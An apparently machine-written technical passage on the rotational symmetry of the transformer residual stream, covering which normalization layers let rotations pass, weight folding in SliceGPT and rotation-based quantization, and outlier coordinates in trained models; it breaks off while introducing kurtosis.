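# Rotational invariance of the transformer residual stream and the role of normalization layers

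## The residual stream and the question of its basis

A transformer is the neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It takes text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a probability for every token that could come next. Between input and output, it keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. Each layer takes its input from that vector and adds its output to it. Researchers call this vector the residual stream, and the number of entries in it is the width, d. The width ranges from the hundreds in small models to the thousands or tens of thousands in large ones.

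The numbers in a trained model's residual stream have a fixed order, so one might ask what number 531 represents. The question only makes sense if position 531 differs in some way from an arbitrary mixture of all the positions. The design of most transformers gives no reason to think it does, because one can rotate the whole stream, adjust the weights to match, and get a model with identical outputs but different numbers inside. Trained models nevertheless have some unusual coordinates. Engineers use such rotations to shrink models and to run them in low-precision arithmetic.

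### One pass through the model

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets the layers pass information to each other. The stream's starting value is the current token's column in the embedding matrix W_E, which has one column of d numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Attention and feed-forward blocks then alternate (GPT-3 has 96 pairs).

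An attention block moves information between tokens, using several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the stream by three reading matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to give every token a query, a key and a value. These are short vectors, often of 64 or 128 numbers. The head takes the dot product of one token's query with the keys of that token and the earlier ones, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The head uses the weights to average the values. A writing matrix, W_O, expands the average to d numbers, which the head adds to the stream.

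A feed-forward block processes each token separately. A reading matrix W_in maps the stream to a longer hidden vector, typically with 4d entries. A fixed nonlinear function then acts on each entry separately, and a writing matrix W_out maps the result back to d numbers for the stream. After the last block, the unembedding matrix W_U maps the stream to one score for each token in the vocabulary.

In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka finds that models from 2024 and 2025 are structurally close to GPT-2, from 2019, but use newer position encodings and activation functions. Most of them use "rotary" position encodings, which rotate only the queries and keys that the reading matrices produce, not the residual stream itself.

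### Normalization

The blocks do not read the stream raw. In the pre-norm design, each block first passes its input through a normalization layer, which brings the vector to a standard size:

x_new = x + f(Norm(x))

Here f is the attention or feed-forward computation. Another normalization follows the last block, just before the unembedding. The original 2017 transformer instead used post-norm, x_new = Norm(x + f(x)), which puts the normalization on the residual path itself. In *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) proved that post-norm models have large gradients near the output at the start of training, which is why they need a slow warm-up of the learning rate. Pre-norm models have well-behaved gradients and can do without the warm-up. Pre-norm has since become the default in many language models, according to *Negligible in Size, Significant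 in Effect* (2026). *LayerRoPE* (2026) classifies Mistral 7B, LLaMA-3 8B and GPT-OSS 20B as pre-norm. *Peri-LN* (2025) examines one exception, a design that normalizes a block's output as well as its input.

Two normalization layers matter here. LayerNorm comes from Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*:

LayerNorm(x)ᵢ = gᵢ · (xᵢ − μ) / σ + bᵢ

The mean μ and the standard deviation σ run over the d coordinates of a single vector. The gain g and the offset b are learned, with one number each per coordinate. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that subtracting the mean contributed little, and dropped it:

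RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = gᵢ · xᵢ / RMS(x), where RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²) / d)

The vector (3, 1, −1, 1) has mean 1 and standard deviation √2. With all gains at 1 and all offsets at 0, LayerNorm turns it into about (1.41, 0, −1.41, 0), which points in a different direction. The original vector's root-mean-square is √3, so RMSNorm gives about (1.73, 0.58, −0.58, 0.58), which is shorter but points in the same direction as the original. The two formulas agree whenever the mean is zero.

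RMS(x) is the length of x divided by √d, so before applying the gain, RMSNorm rescales every vector to length √d and keeps its direction. Zhang and Sennrich measured quality comparable to LayerNorm's, with running times 7% to 64% lower depending on the model. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) notes that most open-weight language models released since 2023 use RMSNorm, including the LLaMA, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families.

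### Coordinates, axes and rotations

A basis is a set of d directions such that every vector can be written in exactly one way as a sum of multiples of them. Those multiples are the vector's coordinates, and the same vector has different coordinates in different bases. For example, the point (3, 4) in the plane lies 5 units from the origin. If the first axis instead points along (0.6, 0.8) and the second along (−0.8, 0.6), the same point has coordinates (5, 0).

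An orthogonal matrix carries out this kind of change of description. It is a square matrix R whose transpose is its inverse (RᵀR = I), and multiplying by it preserves lengths and angles. Orthogonal matrices include reflections as well as rotations, but the distinction rarely matters for transformers, so "rotation" here refers to both.

Now suppose the model represents some property of the text, such as "this passage is in French", by adding a vector of length 1 to the stream. Interpretability researchers call such a property a feature. If the vector points along one of the stream's own axes, a single coordinate carries the whole feature. If it points in a random direction, every coordinate gets a little. How much is easy to work out. The squares of the d coordinates sum to 1, and in a random direction no coordinate has an advantage over another, so each square averages 1/d. The typical size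 of a coordinate is therefore 1/√d. (*A Nearly Tight Bound for Fitting an Ellipsoid to Gaussian Random Points* (2022) states the fact in general form: the squared dot product of a random unit vector with any fixed one averages 1/d.)

At a width of 1,280 this comes to about 0.028. Any k coordinates together hold a share of the squared length close to k/d, as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains, so twenty coordinates out of 1,280 would hold only about 1.6%. If the stream's axes are arbitrary, no coordinate should stand out, and one that does is a sign that something distinguishes its axis from the others.

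### The 2021 argument

Elhage and colleagues argued in 2021 that the stream's axes are arbitrary. Every block reads from the stream through one matrix and writes its result back through another. Suppose we replace the stream x everywhere by Rx, where R is a rotation. If we also replace each reading matrix W by WRᵀ, the block computes WRᵀRx = Wx, the same values as before. We replace each writing matrix W by RW, so that its output is rotated too. If we treat the embedding and the unembedding in the same way, the model's outputs do not change. All the blocks must use the same R because they share one stream, as *ARO* (2026) stresses.

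The 2021 paper describes the residual stream as having no "privileged basis". It concludes that looking for meaning in individual coordinates, as one might with neurons, makes little sense. One can still study directions in the stream, but has to find them by some method other than examining the coordinates one by one.

The weak point of the argument as given is that it leaves out normalization. Without normalization, any invertible matrix could replace R, but normalization depends on the vector's length, so only rotations work. The learned gains need separate handling because they act on each coordinate individually. As Elhage and colleagues say in an appendix, everything in LayerNorm except the division by a single number can be folded into the neighbouring weights, though the details differ between LayerNorm and RMSNorm.

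A different objection is that the stream is not really linear. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, an undated note, points out that adding a vector to the stream at one layer does not lead to a predictable sum later on, because later blocks respond to the change through their nonlinear functions and normalization layers. The note concludes that nobody should justify interpretability methods by appeal to the linearity of the architecture. That seems a fair warning about methods that add vectors to the stream and assume the effect will carry through. It does not affect the rotation argument, which requires only that the operations at the edges of each block can absorb R, however nonlinear the block is inside. The normalization layer needs care because it sits at one of those edges, whereas the feed-forward nonlinearity is inside the block.

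### Why neurons are different

The hidden vector inside a feed-forward block lacks this freedom. The block applies a nonlinear function to each number separately, which treats the coordinate axes differently from all other directions. For example, ReLU, a common choice, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Because the results differ, no adjustment of the neighbouring matrices can compensate for a general rotation of the hidden vector.

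*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) says that the activation function "breaks the symmetry", and typically reserves the word "neuron" for coordinates that are special in this way. Under that usage, the residual stream's coordinates are not neurons. Many papers, however, call any coordinate of any vector in a network a neuron.

Because the nonlinearity singles out individual neurons, it makes sense to ask what each one does, but the answer may not be clear. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which a network may store more features than it has neurons by giving the features slightly overlapping directions that run across many neurons.

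### Architecture and training

People use "privileged basis" for two different claims: that a network's architecture treats certain axes differently from others, or that the axes of a trained model differ measurably from axes chosen at random. Given a suitable normalization layer, the rotation argument settles the first claim for the residual stream, but not the second.

The argument proves that every trained model belongs to a large family of rotated models with the same outputs, but it doesn't determine which member training produces. Before training, no member is favoured, at least if the initial weights are independent Gaussian draws of equal variance, because these have the same distribution in every rotated frame. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) describes the stream as having "no rotational preference before training", which leaves open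 whether training creates one.

Training can introduce a preference for particular axes because the optimizer, the rule that updates the weights, may depend on the axes even when the model's outputs do not. Adam, the usual optimizer, adjusts the step size for each weight separately, based on a running average of that weight's squared gradients. Squaring a vector's entries and then rotating it gives a different result from rotating it first. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, analyzes a related symmetry, in which two matrices affect the model only through their product. Rotated copies of the same starting model stay equivalent under plain gradient descent, but under Adam they stop being equivalent at the first step. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found coordinates with extreme values in a trained model's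 residual stream, which the 2021 argument would not lead one to expect, and tentatively attributed them to Adam.

In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested 12 language models to see how unusual trained axes are overall, leaving aside the extreme ones. In one comparison, they gave two models the same 627 sentences and matched each coordinate of one to the best-correlated coordinate of the other. They then measured how well the matched pairs correlated on held-back sentences, and repeated this after a random rotation. If the axes were arbitrary, rotating them should make no difference. The average correlation was 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 with rotated ones, a small gap, but the models' own axes scored higher in all 12 pairs. They also matched human brain recordings and linguistic labels, such as whether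 a sentence is grammatical, better than random axes did.

de Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that gave the best match, and it did far better than the models' own axes when the target was another model or a linguistic label. Most of the structure that such matching can find does not lie along the axes, then, even though the axes hold slightly more of it than chance would give them.

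Their measurements over the course of training are relevant to the two senses of "privileged". They followed five sizes of Pythia, a family of models with public checkpoints, and compared models that differed only in random seed and data order. Before training, the advantage of the models' own axes averaged 0.003, statistically indistinguishable from zero. By the end it had grown to 0.014. This is roughly what one would expect if the architecture is neutral or nearly neutral and training favors the models' own axes. The study did not vary the optimizer, so these results do not identify Adam as the cause.

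We next establish which normalization layers let a rotation pass through exactly, because everything else depends on it. We then use seven cases to show the practical consequences of the freedom to rotate. Anthropic's 2023 experiments, and later ones that swap the optimizer, test what causes the unusual coordinates. SliceGPT rotates trained models to delete dimensions, while QuaRot and SpinQuant rotate them to store and compute numbers with very few bits. The last two cases concern interpretation, first comparing two models whose coordinates may differ by a rotation, and then trying to read a meaning off a single coordinate.

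## Which normalization layers let a rotation pass through

In a pre-norm model, a normalization layer stands between the residual stream and every reading matrix, so a rotation R of the stream has to get through that layer before the adjusted reading matrix WRᵀ can cancel it. It gets through if normalizing a rotated vector gives the same result as rotating the normalized one:

Norm(Rx) = R · Norm(x)

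A normalization layer is equivariant to rotation if rotating its input rotates its output in the same way. RMSNorm is equivariant if it has no gain. With a gain it generally is not, and LayerNorm is not even without one. The normalization layers in almost all trained models are therefore not equivariant as they stand. However, the part that breaks equivariance is usually a fixed linear operation that one can fold into a neighbouring weight matrix, and the layer that remains is exactly equivariant. Some designs put a gain where no weight matrix can absorb it, and in those designs the architecture itself makes the coordinate axes special.

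### RMSNorm without a gain

Rotations preserve length. Write ‖x‖ for the length of x. Its square is xᵀx, and the squared length of Rx is

(Rx)ᵀ(Rx) = xᵀRᵀRx = xᵀx

because RᵀR = I. The root-mean-square of a vector is its length divided by √d, so x and Rx have the same root-mean-square, and

Rx / RMS(Rx) = Rx / RMS(x) = R · (x / RMS(x))

The proof uses only one fact about RMSNorm, which is that the layer multiplies the vector by a single number determined by the vector's length. Implementations usually add a small constant ε under the square root to avoid dividing by zero. The proof still holds, because √(‖x‖²/d + ε) also depends only on the length. *Output-Aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (Thrash, Chen and Kolouri, 2026) includes ε in its version of the proof.

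### The theorem for a whole network

In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) extended this to a theorem about entire transformers, which they needed for a method that rotates the stream and then deletes some of its dimensions. They call the property computational invariance. If all of a transformer's normalization layers are RMSNorm without gains, then for any orthogonal d × d matrix R, the network in the right-hand column computes the same outputs as the original.

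| Part of the network | Original | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | W_E | R W_E |
| Reading matrix of each block | W_in | W_in Rᵀ |
| Bias after reading | b_in | b_in |
| Writing matrix of each block | W_out | R W_out |
| Bias after writing | b_out | R b_out |
| Unembedding | W_U | W_U Rᵀ |
| Bias after unembedding | b_U | b_U |

Ashkboos and colleagues write each token's vector as a row, so the factors in their formulas come in the opposite order. W_in stands for all the matrices in a block that read the stream. In an attention block, these are the query, key and value matrices. A feed-forward block has one such matrix, or two in the "gated" versions that multiply two hidden vectors together. In models that add a learned vector for each position at the start, those vectors must be rotated too.

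To see why the theorem holds, follow one token through both networks. The original starts with a vector x, a column of W_E, and the rotated network starts with Rx. The first normalization layer turns x into n = x / RMS(x) in the original and, by the proof above, into Rn in the rotated network. The reading matrix then gives

W_in Rᵀ R n = W_in n

which is what the original computes. Adding b_in changes nothing, so both networks now hold identical numbers. From here to the writing matrix, they stay identical. They have the same queries and keys, the same attention weights and the same neuron activations. As Thrash and colleagues point out, the nonlinear function inside the block does not have to commute with R, because R has already cancelled before the function acts. The same goes for anything else inside the block, including the rotary position encodings and the extra normalization that some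 models apply to their queries and keys.

Call the hidden result h. The original block outputs z = W_out h + b_out, and the rotated block outputs R W_out h + R b_out = Rz. The addition to the stream gives

Rx + Rz = R(x + z)

so the second block starts in the same position as the first, with the original's vector multiplied by R. The argument repeats up to the last block. The final normalization gives Rn for the new n, and the unembedding computes W_U Rᵀ R n = W_U n, the original's scores for the next token.

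Ashkboos and colleagues write out the forward pass with each normalization applied to the sum x + z, which is the post-norm arrangement. Their proof also works for pre-norm, because a gain-free RMSNorm commutes with R wherever it is placed. The placement matters only when the layers have gains.

### Why the change of basis has to be a rotation

Without normalization, any invertible matrix A could replace R, since reading matrices W_in A⁻¹ would cancel it. Dividing each vector by its length rules out nearly all of these matrices.

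Suppose A doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second alone, and x = (3, 4), which has length 5. For simplicity, we divide by the length rather than the root-mean-square, which differs only by the constant factor √d. Normalizing x should give (0.6, 0.8). Stretching x first gives (6, 4), which has length √52 ≈ 7.21, and dividing by that length and then undoing the stretch gives (0.42, 0.55). This vector has the right direction but only 5/7.21 ≈ 0.69 of the correct length. For x = (4, 3), the ratio is 5/√73 ≈ 0.59. Because the error depends on the input, no fixed change to the weights can correct it.

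In general the factor is ‖x‖/‖Ax‖, and the weights can make up for it only if it is the same for every x. That requires ‖Ax‖ = s‖x‖ for some fixed number s. Lengths determine dot products, through the identity

x · y = (‖x + y‖² − ‖x‖² − ‖y‖²) / 2

so the matrix A/s preserves every dot product as well as every length, which is another way of saying that it is orthogonal. A must therefore be a rotation times a single number. The number s only makes the whole stream longer or shorter, and normalization removes it again (exactly so if ε is zero), so the freedom that matters is the rotation.

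Requiring the matrix to be orthogonal removes only about half of the freedom. An invertible d × d matrix has d² independent entries, while an orthogonal one has d(d − 1)/2 independent parameters. At a width of 4,096, these come to about 16.8 million and 8.4 million. The same halving appears in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024), which describes attacks that use only queries to a model. For under $20 in queries, the researchers recovered the unembedding matrices of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, up to multiplication by an unknown square matrix, which leaves d² unknowns. They also proved that an attacker could in principle narrow this down to an unknown orthogonal matrix, with about d²/2 unknowns, but they had no efficient algorithm for doing so. Under certain formal assumptions, no attack can do better, because rotated copies of a model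 give the same answers to every query.

### A worked example with a gain and a mean

The two parts of a normalization layer that get in the way are the gain and the subtraction of the mean. Both are easy to see in two dimensions. Take x = (3, 4) again, keep dividing by the length, and let

R = (1/√2) [[1, 1], [1, −1]]

This matrix is its own inverse, so multiplying by R again undoes the rotation. The rotated vector, Rx = (4.95, −0.71), also has length 5.

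Plain normalization commutes with the rotation. Dividing the rotated vector by its length, 5, gives (0.99, −0.14), and rotating back gives (0.6, 0.8), the same as normalizing x directly.

Adding a gain of (2, 1) doubles the first coordinate after the division, so the layer maps the original vector to (1.2, 0.8). In the rotated basis, the gain doubles the first rotated coordinate, which is a mixture of the two original ones. The result is (1.98, −0.14), and rotating it back gives (1.30, 1.50) instead of (1.2, 0.8).

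Mean subtraction does not let a rotation pass through either. The mean of 3 and 4 is 3.5, so the original vector becomes (−0.5, 0.5), and dividing by its length gives (−0.71, 0.71). The rotated vector has a mean of 2.12. Subtracting that leaves (2.83, −2.83), and normalizing gives (0.71, −0.71). Rotating back gives (0, 1), so even the direction differs from the unrotated result, by 45 degrees.

Folding the gain into the reading matrix that follows it fixes the problem. A gain is a multiplication by diag(g), the matrix with the gains on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If n is the normalized vector, the block computes W_in diag(g) n, and the result is the same whether diag(g) is applied in the layer or is already part of the reading matrix. Suppose the reading matrix has the single row (1, 1), which adds the two coordinates. The original model computes 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0. Folding turns the row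 into (2, 1) and leaves the layer with plain division. Rotating the folded row gives (2.12, 0.71), and its dot product with the rotated, normalized vector (0.99, −0.14) is 2.1 − 0.1 = 2.0, which matches the original. Without folding, the rotated row would be (1.41, 0) and the result would be 2.8.

The mean has to move the other way, back into whatever wrote to the stream. Subtracting the mean is also a linear operation. It multiplies the vector by

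M = I − (1/d) 11ᵀ

where 1 is the vector whose entries are all 1. In two dimensions M is [[0.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 0.5]]. Suppose that (3, 4) is the sum of an embedding (1, 3) and one block's output (2, 1). Centring each separately gives (−1, 1) and (0.5, −0.5), which add up to (−0.5, 0.5), just what centring the total would give. If every contribution to the stream already has mean zero, then so does the stream, and the layer has nothing left to subtract. Rotating (−0.5, 0.5) gives (0, −0.71), dividing by the length gives (0, −1), and rotating back gives (−0.71, 0.71), which is correct.

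In both repairs, the folding comes before the rotation, because the reverse order would apply the gain, or take the mean, along the wrong axes.

### Converting a LayerNorm model

The standard deviation of a vector is the root-mean-square of what is left after subtracting its mean, so LayerNorm without its gain and offset is a multiplication by M followed by a plain RMSNorm. Ashkboos and colleagues used this to convert LayerNorm models into RMSNorm models with the same outputs, and then applied their theorem. Write g and b for the gain and offset of the layer in front of a given block. With the folding and the rotation combined, the new parts are:

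- embedding: R M W_E
- writing matrix and its bias: R M W_out and R M b_out
- reading matrix: W_in diag(g) Rᵀ
- bias after reading: b_in + W_in b
- unembedding: W_U diag(g) Rᵀ, with g from the final layer, and an added bias W_U b

This procedure adds biases to a model whose reading matrices have none. The same procedure, without M and b, applies to an RMSNorm model with gains.

In a pre-norm model, the mean can be removed from the stream itself, not just from the copy that LayerNorm passes to a block, without changing the model's output. This is because every block, and the unembedding too, reads the stream through a LayerNorm that discards the mean. For the same reason, adding 100 to every coordinate of a token's stream at any layer would leave the output unchanged. Anyone comparing or interpreting the streams of such models should therefore subtract the mean first, since no later part of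 the model can use it.

So LayerNorm does have one architectural preference. Mean subtraction removes the component of the stream along u = (1, 1, …, 1)/√d, the all-ones direction, and treats all directions perpendicular to u alike. In terms of u, the centring matrix is M = I − uuᵀ, and rotating it gives

R M Rᵀ = I − (Ru)(Ru)ᵀ

This equals M only if Ru is u or −u. A LayerNorm with equal gains and no offset is therefore equivariant under exactly those rotations that map the all-ones line to itself.

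However, this preference does not favor any single coordinate, because the all-ones direction has the same component, 1/√d, along every axis. It is also the only direction along which the blocks receive no information. If we choose R so that it rotates u onto the last axis, the last coordinate of the converted stream is zero for every token. We can then delete that coordinate without affecting the output, after a small constant correction for averaging over d − 1 coordinates instead of d, so a LayerNorm model of width d is in effect an RMSNorm model of width d − 1.

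Gains give the axes no significance in a finished model, because folding the gains leaves the model's function unchanged. During training, however, each gain is a separate parameter tied to one coordinate, so the gains could influence which of the many equivalent models training reaches. Later experiments with different optimizers address this possibility.

### A numerical test

Bouquet, Khodamoradi and colleagues (2026) tested six normalization layers in *KroQuant*. They rotated a batch of 32 random vectors with a random 64 × 64 orthogonal matrix, normalized them, rotated them back, and compared the results with the original vectors normalized without rotation. The table gives the largest difference in any coordinate.

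| Layer | How it differs from plain RMSNorm | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | – | 0.0000017 |
| LayerNorm | subtracts the mean of the coordinates | 0.92 |
| BatchNorm | standardizes each coordinate across the batch | 1.3 |
| GroupNorm | standardizes groups of coordinates separately | 2.1 |
| AdaLN | LayerNorm with a gain and offset computed from another input | 4.2 |
| AdaRMSNorm | RMSNorm with a gain computed from another input | 4.4 |

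The RMSNorm error is rounding error. That layer must have had equal gains, because unequal gains would have failed, as (2, 1) did in the example. The other errors are as large as the normalized values, which are typically around 1.

One random matrix is enough here because the proof covers RMSNorm, and a single counterexample shows that each of the other layers is not equivariant. The error sizes are less informative, since they are the largest among 2,048 numbers, and those of the adaptive layers also depend on the particular gains drawn. LayerNorm is closer to equivariant than 0.92 suggests, because nearly all of its error lies along two directions out of 64, the all-ones direction and the direction that the rotation maps to it. If the test vectors were Gaussian, a typical error in one coordinate would be about √(2/64), or 0.18.

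The test also covers only the layers as they stand, without folding. LayerNorm fails it, yet a pre-norm LayerNorm model has an exact rotated copy, because the part that fails is a fixed linear operation that can be folded into the weight matrix next to it. AdaLN does not meet this condition. Bouquet and colleagues study diffusion transformers, which generate images by removing noise in many steps, and AdaLN recomputes its gain at each step. A weight matrix that had absorbed the gain for one step would be wrong at the next. They conclude that in these models any such transformation of the activations has to run as an extra computation at every linear layer in every step, whereas in language models it can usually be merged into the weights beforehand.

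### Where folding fails

Language models can run into the same difficulty with perfectly ordinary gains, if the gains are in the wrong place. The post-norm design of the original transformer is the oldest case:

x_new = g ⊙ RMSNorm(x + f(x))

Here ⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication, and RMSNorm has no gain of its own. (The original transformer used LayerNorm, which adds a further problem because it subtracts the mean.) In a pre-norm model, the vector scaled by the gain goes only into a reading matrix, so the gain can be folded into that matrix. In a post-norm model, the scaled vector is the residual stream itself, so it also travels along the residual path to the next addition, where there is no matrix to fold the gain into. Moving the gain into the next reading matrix would give the block the right input but leave the wrong vector on the residual path.

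Rotating such a model would require replacing diag(g) with R diag(g) Rᵀ. For the gain (2, 1) and the example's matrix R, this is [[1.5, 0.5], [0.5, 1.5]]. It gives the right answer, (1.2, 0.8) after rotating back, but it is not a gain because it mixes the coordinates. If all the gains differ, R diag(g) Rᵀ is diagonal only when R at most reorders the axes and flips some of their signs. The neurons in a feed-forward block have the same limited freedom. The architecture of a post-norm model with unequal gains therefore privileges the coordinate axes, and the 2021 argument does not apply.

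Rotations fail to pass through because the layer learns a separate gain for each coordinate. A layer with a single learned scale for the whole vector would let them through wherever it was placed.

More recent models have gains in another awkward place, at the end of a block:

x_new = x + g ⊙ RMSNorm(f(x))

Google's Gemma 2 normalizes both the input and the output of each block, and OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, normalizes only the output. Neither normalizes the residual path itself, so the design resembles pre-norm, and Gemma 2's input gain can be folded into the weights as usual. The output gain g can't be folded into the writing matrix before it, because the layer divides by the root-mean-square before applying the gain. If we multiplied the writing matrix by diag(g), the layer would divide by the root-mean-square of the scaled vector, which is the wrong value and varies with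 the input. There is also no later matrix to absorb the gain, because the output is added directly to the stream. Rotating the model exactly would therefore require a new d × d matrix, R diag(g), after each output normalization. At a width of 4,096, this adds 16.8 million multiplications per token in every block, which defeats the purpose if the rotation was meant to reduce computation.

For interpretation, whether any gain acts on a vector that enters the stream without passing through another weight matrix matters more than whether the model is pre-norm or post-norm. If one does, each coordinate of the block's output has its own learned scale, so one can't dismiss the axes as arbitrary on architectural grounds. The coordinates still may not mean anything to a human reader, as is also true of feed-forward neurons.

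Elementwise substitutes for normalization remove the freedom to rotate the residual stream. Dynamic Tanh replaces each coordinate xᵢ with tanh(αxᵢ), where α is one learned number for the whole layer, and then applies a gain and an offset. With α = 0.2 and no gain or offset, it turns (3, 4) into (0.54, 0.66), but rotating by 45° first and rotating back afterwards gives (0.44, 0.63). Folding can't fix this, because the nonlinear function itself acts along the axes, as ReLU does on neurons. When αxᵢ is close to zero, tanh is nearly linear, so a model that stayed in that range would be approximately, but not exactly, rotatable.

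### Two mistakes in practice

Folding works in principle in a pre-norm model, but it is easy to get wrong when the embedding and unembedding share a matrix. Many models, especially small ones, do this to save memory, so that W_U = W_Eᵀ. Rotation alone preserves this relationship, since the new unembedding W_EᵀRᵀ is the transpose of the new embedding R W_E. Folding in the gain g of the final normalization layer generally breaks it, because the gain belongs only in the unembedding, which becomes W_Eᵀ diag(g) Rᵀ. Software that folds the gain into a single shared matrix will therefore also rescale the input embeddings and change the model's outputs.

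The remedy is to copy the matrix before folding. The smallest GPT-2 model has 124 million parameters, a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a width of 768, so the copy adds 38.6 million parameters, an increase of almost a third. The relative increase is much smaller for a large model.

Another mistake is to fold the gain into only some of the matrices that need it. After folding, the normalization layer no longer applies its gain, so every matrix applied to its output must have absorbed it. An ordinary feed-forward block has one or two such matrices. A mixture-of-experts model replaces that block with many parallel networks, called experts, and a small router that selects a few of them for each token. The router and all the experts receive the same normalized vector, so the gain must be folded into the router as well as every expert.

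Sukthanker, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond 4 Bits*, ran into this with OLMoE, a model with 64 experts in each such block. They were studying quantization, which rounds a model's weights to a coarse grid to save memory, and at 2 bits per weight OLMoE appeared to collapse. The cause turned out to be the folding. Once they had folded the gain into all 64 experts, the rotated model matched the original, and a 2-bit version kept about 95% of the original's average score on question-answering tasks. (That version stored separate lookup tables for each expert and so used more than 2 bits per weight in total. Within the 2-bit budget the figure was 92%.)

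Sukthanker and colleagues found what looks like the same fault in GSQ, which also rotates the model before quantizing it. They tested the rotated OLMoE before any quantization, when it should have behaved exactly like the original. Its average over seven question-answering tasks was 29.5, against 68.1 for the original; random guessing would score about 29. On GSM8K, which contains grade-school arithmetic problems, its score fell from 33.7 to zero. Two versions of the software library gave the same average. They name the incomplete fold as the most likely cause but did not confirm it. Instead, they ran GSQ without the rotation, which brought the 2-bit model to 61.0.

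Comparing the rotated model with the original at full precision takes little work and separates algebra mistakes from compression damage. The theorem implies that their outputs are identical up to rounding, so if the rotated model scores even a few points lower, the likely explanation is a bug.

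## Anthropic's 2023 experiments on a 200-million-parameter model

In trained models, some coordinates of the residual stream have far larger values than the rest, which would not happen if its axes were arbitrary. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) reported in *LLM.int8()* that a handful of coordinates had values up to 20 times larger than the others, at the same positions for most tokens and in most layers. For comparison, the largest of 1,280 independent Gaussian values is usually about 3.5 standard deviations from the mean.

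In 2023, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic distinguished the question of what the large values in the residual stream do for the model from the question of why they lie along coordinate axes, when the architecture would work equally well with any other directions. Their experiments address the second question.

### Outlier coordinates from BERT to Qwen3

Dettmers and colleagues encountered the problem while trying to run large models with 8-bit integers. That format has only 255 levels, so if the range must include one huge value, many ordinary values round to zero. They called a coordinate an outlier if it reached a magnitude of 6 in at least 25% of the layers and 6% of the token positions. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, a text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outlier values, all in six coordinates. Setting the outlier coordinates to zero raised the model's perplexity (the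 exponential of its loss, so lower is better) by 600% to 1,000%, while zeroing seven random coordinates raised it by 0.1%. In a blog post, *LLM int8 and emergent features* (2022), Dettmers gave the size of the outliers as about 15 in a 6-billion-parameter model, 60 at 13 billion and 95 at 66 billion.

These measurements don't quite establish that the residual stream itself has outliers. Dettmers and colleagues measured the vectors that enter the attention projections and the first feed-forward matrix. In a pre-norm model, most of those vectors are copies of the stream that have already passed through a normalization layer. A large gain in that layer could make a coordinate look like an outlier even if the stream has none.

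In *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020) had already reported outliers in the vectors that pass from layer to layer in BERT, an early Google model that fills in masked words, and its successor RoBERTa. In BERT, coordinate 557 held the smallest value in 96.6% of token vectors. They traced the outliers to the learned vectors that mark each token's position, partly because a RoBERTa trained without these vectors had no outliers. But that model had hardly learned anything, with a perplexity of 354 against 4.3 for the version with position vectors, so the outliers may be missing because the training failed.

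In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) attributed outliers to the gains and offsets of LayerNorm. Setting 48 of these parameters to zero at RoBERTa's outlier positions raised the loss from 1.99 to 7.85, while zeroing 48 others chosen at random raised it only to 2.00.

But BERT and RoBERTa are post-norm models, so the 2021 argument never applied to them. GPT-2 is a fairer test because it is pre-norm. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured how much each coordinate contributes to cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. In layer 11 of GPT-2's 12, three of the 768 coordinates accounted for 81% of the average similarity between randomly chosen tokens.

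Model designs have changed considerably since then, but the outliers persist. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 24 recent checkpoints. In 20 of them, at least one value was above 100 and more than 1,000 times the median for its token. The peaks ranged from the low hundreds in some Qwen3.5 models to 696,320 in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and in 22 of the 24 checkpoints the peak was in the residual stream. Gemma 3 has a gain on each block's output, so its axes are special by design. The outliers are harder to explain in plain pre-norm models such as Qwen3, which has peaks of up to 35,328.

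A peak like this may occur on only one token, often the first. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for coordinates that are large on most tokens, which is closer to what Dettmers and colleagues described. They found them in all four of the recent models they examined. In Qwen3-235B, coordinate 1423 is large for most tokens. Qwen3-Next has no extreme peaks (no value in its stream exceeds 38.5), but coordinate 1572 is consistently larger than the rest.

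Which coordinates become outliers seems to depend on chance. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, compared three 410-million-parameter Pythia models trained from different random seeds. At the token with the largest values, the top three coordinates were 357, 130 and 966 in one model, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. In the run they followed through training, the eventual top three had taken the lead by about step 4,000 of 143,000. Position 357 is therefore not special in itself, but we still need to explain why the large values line up with any axis, when nearly all directions lie between the axes.

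### Kurtosis as a test

Counting values above a threshold is a crude way to detect this, since the count depends on the threshold and on the overall scale of the stream. Elhage and colleagues wanted a measure that avoids both problems, and chose kurtosis. For a vector with coordinates x₁, …, x_d and mean μ, it is

kurtosis(x) = [(1/d) Σ (xᵢ − μ)⁴] / [(1/d) Σ (xᵢ − μ)²]²

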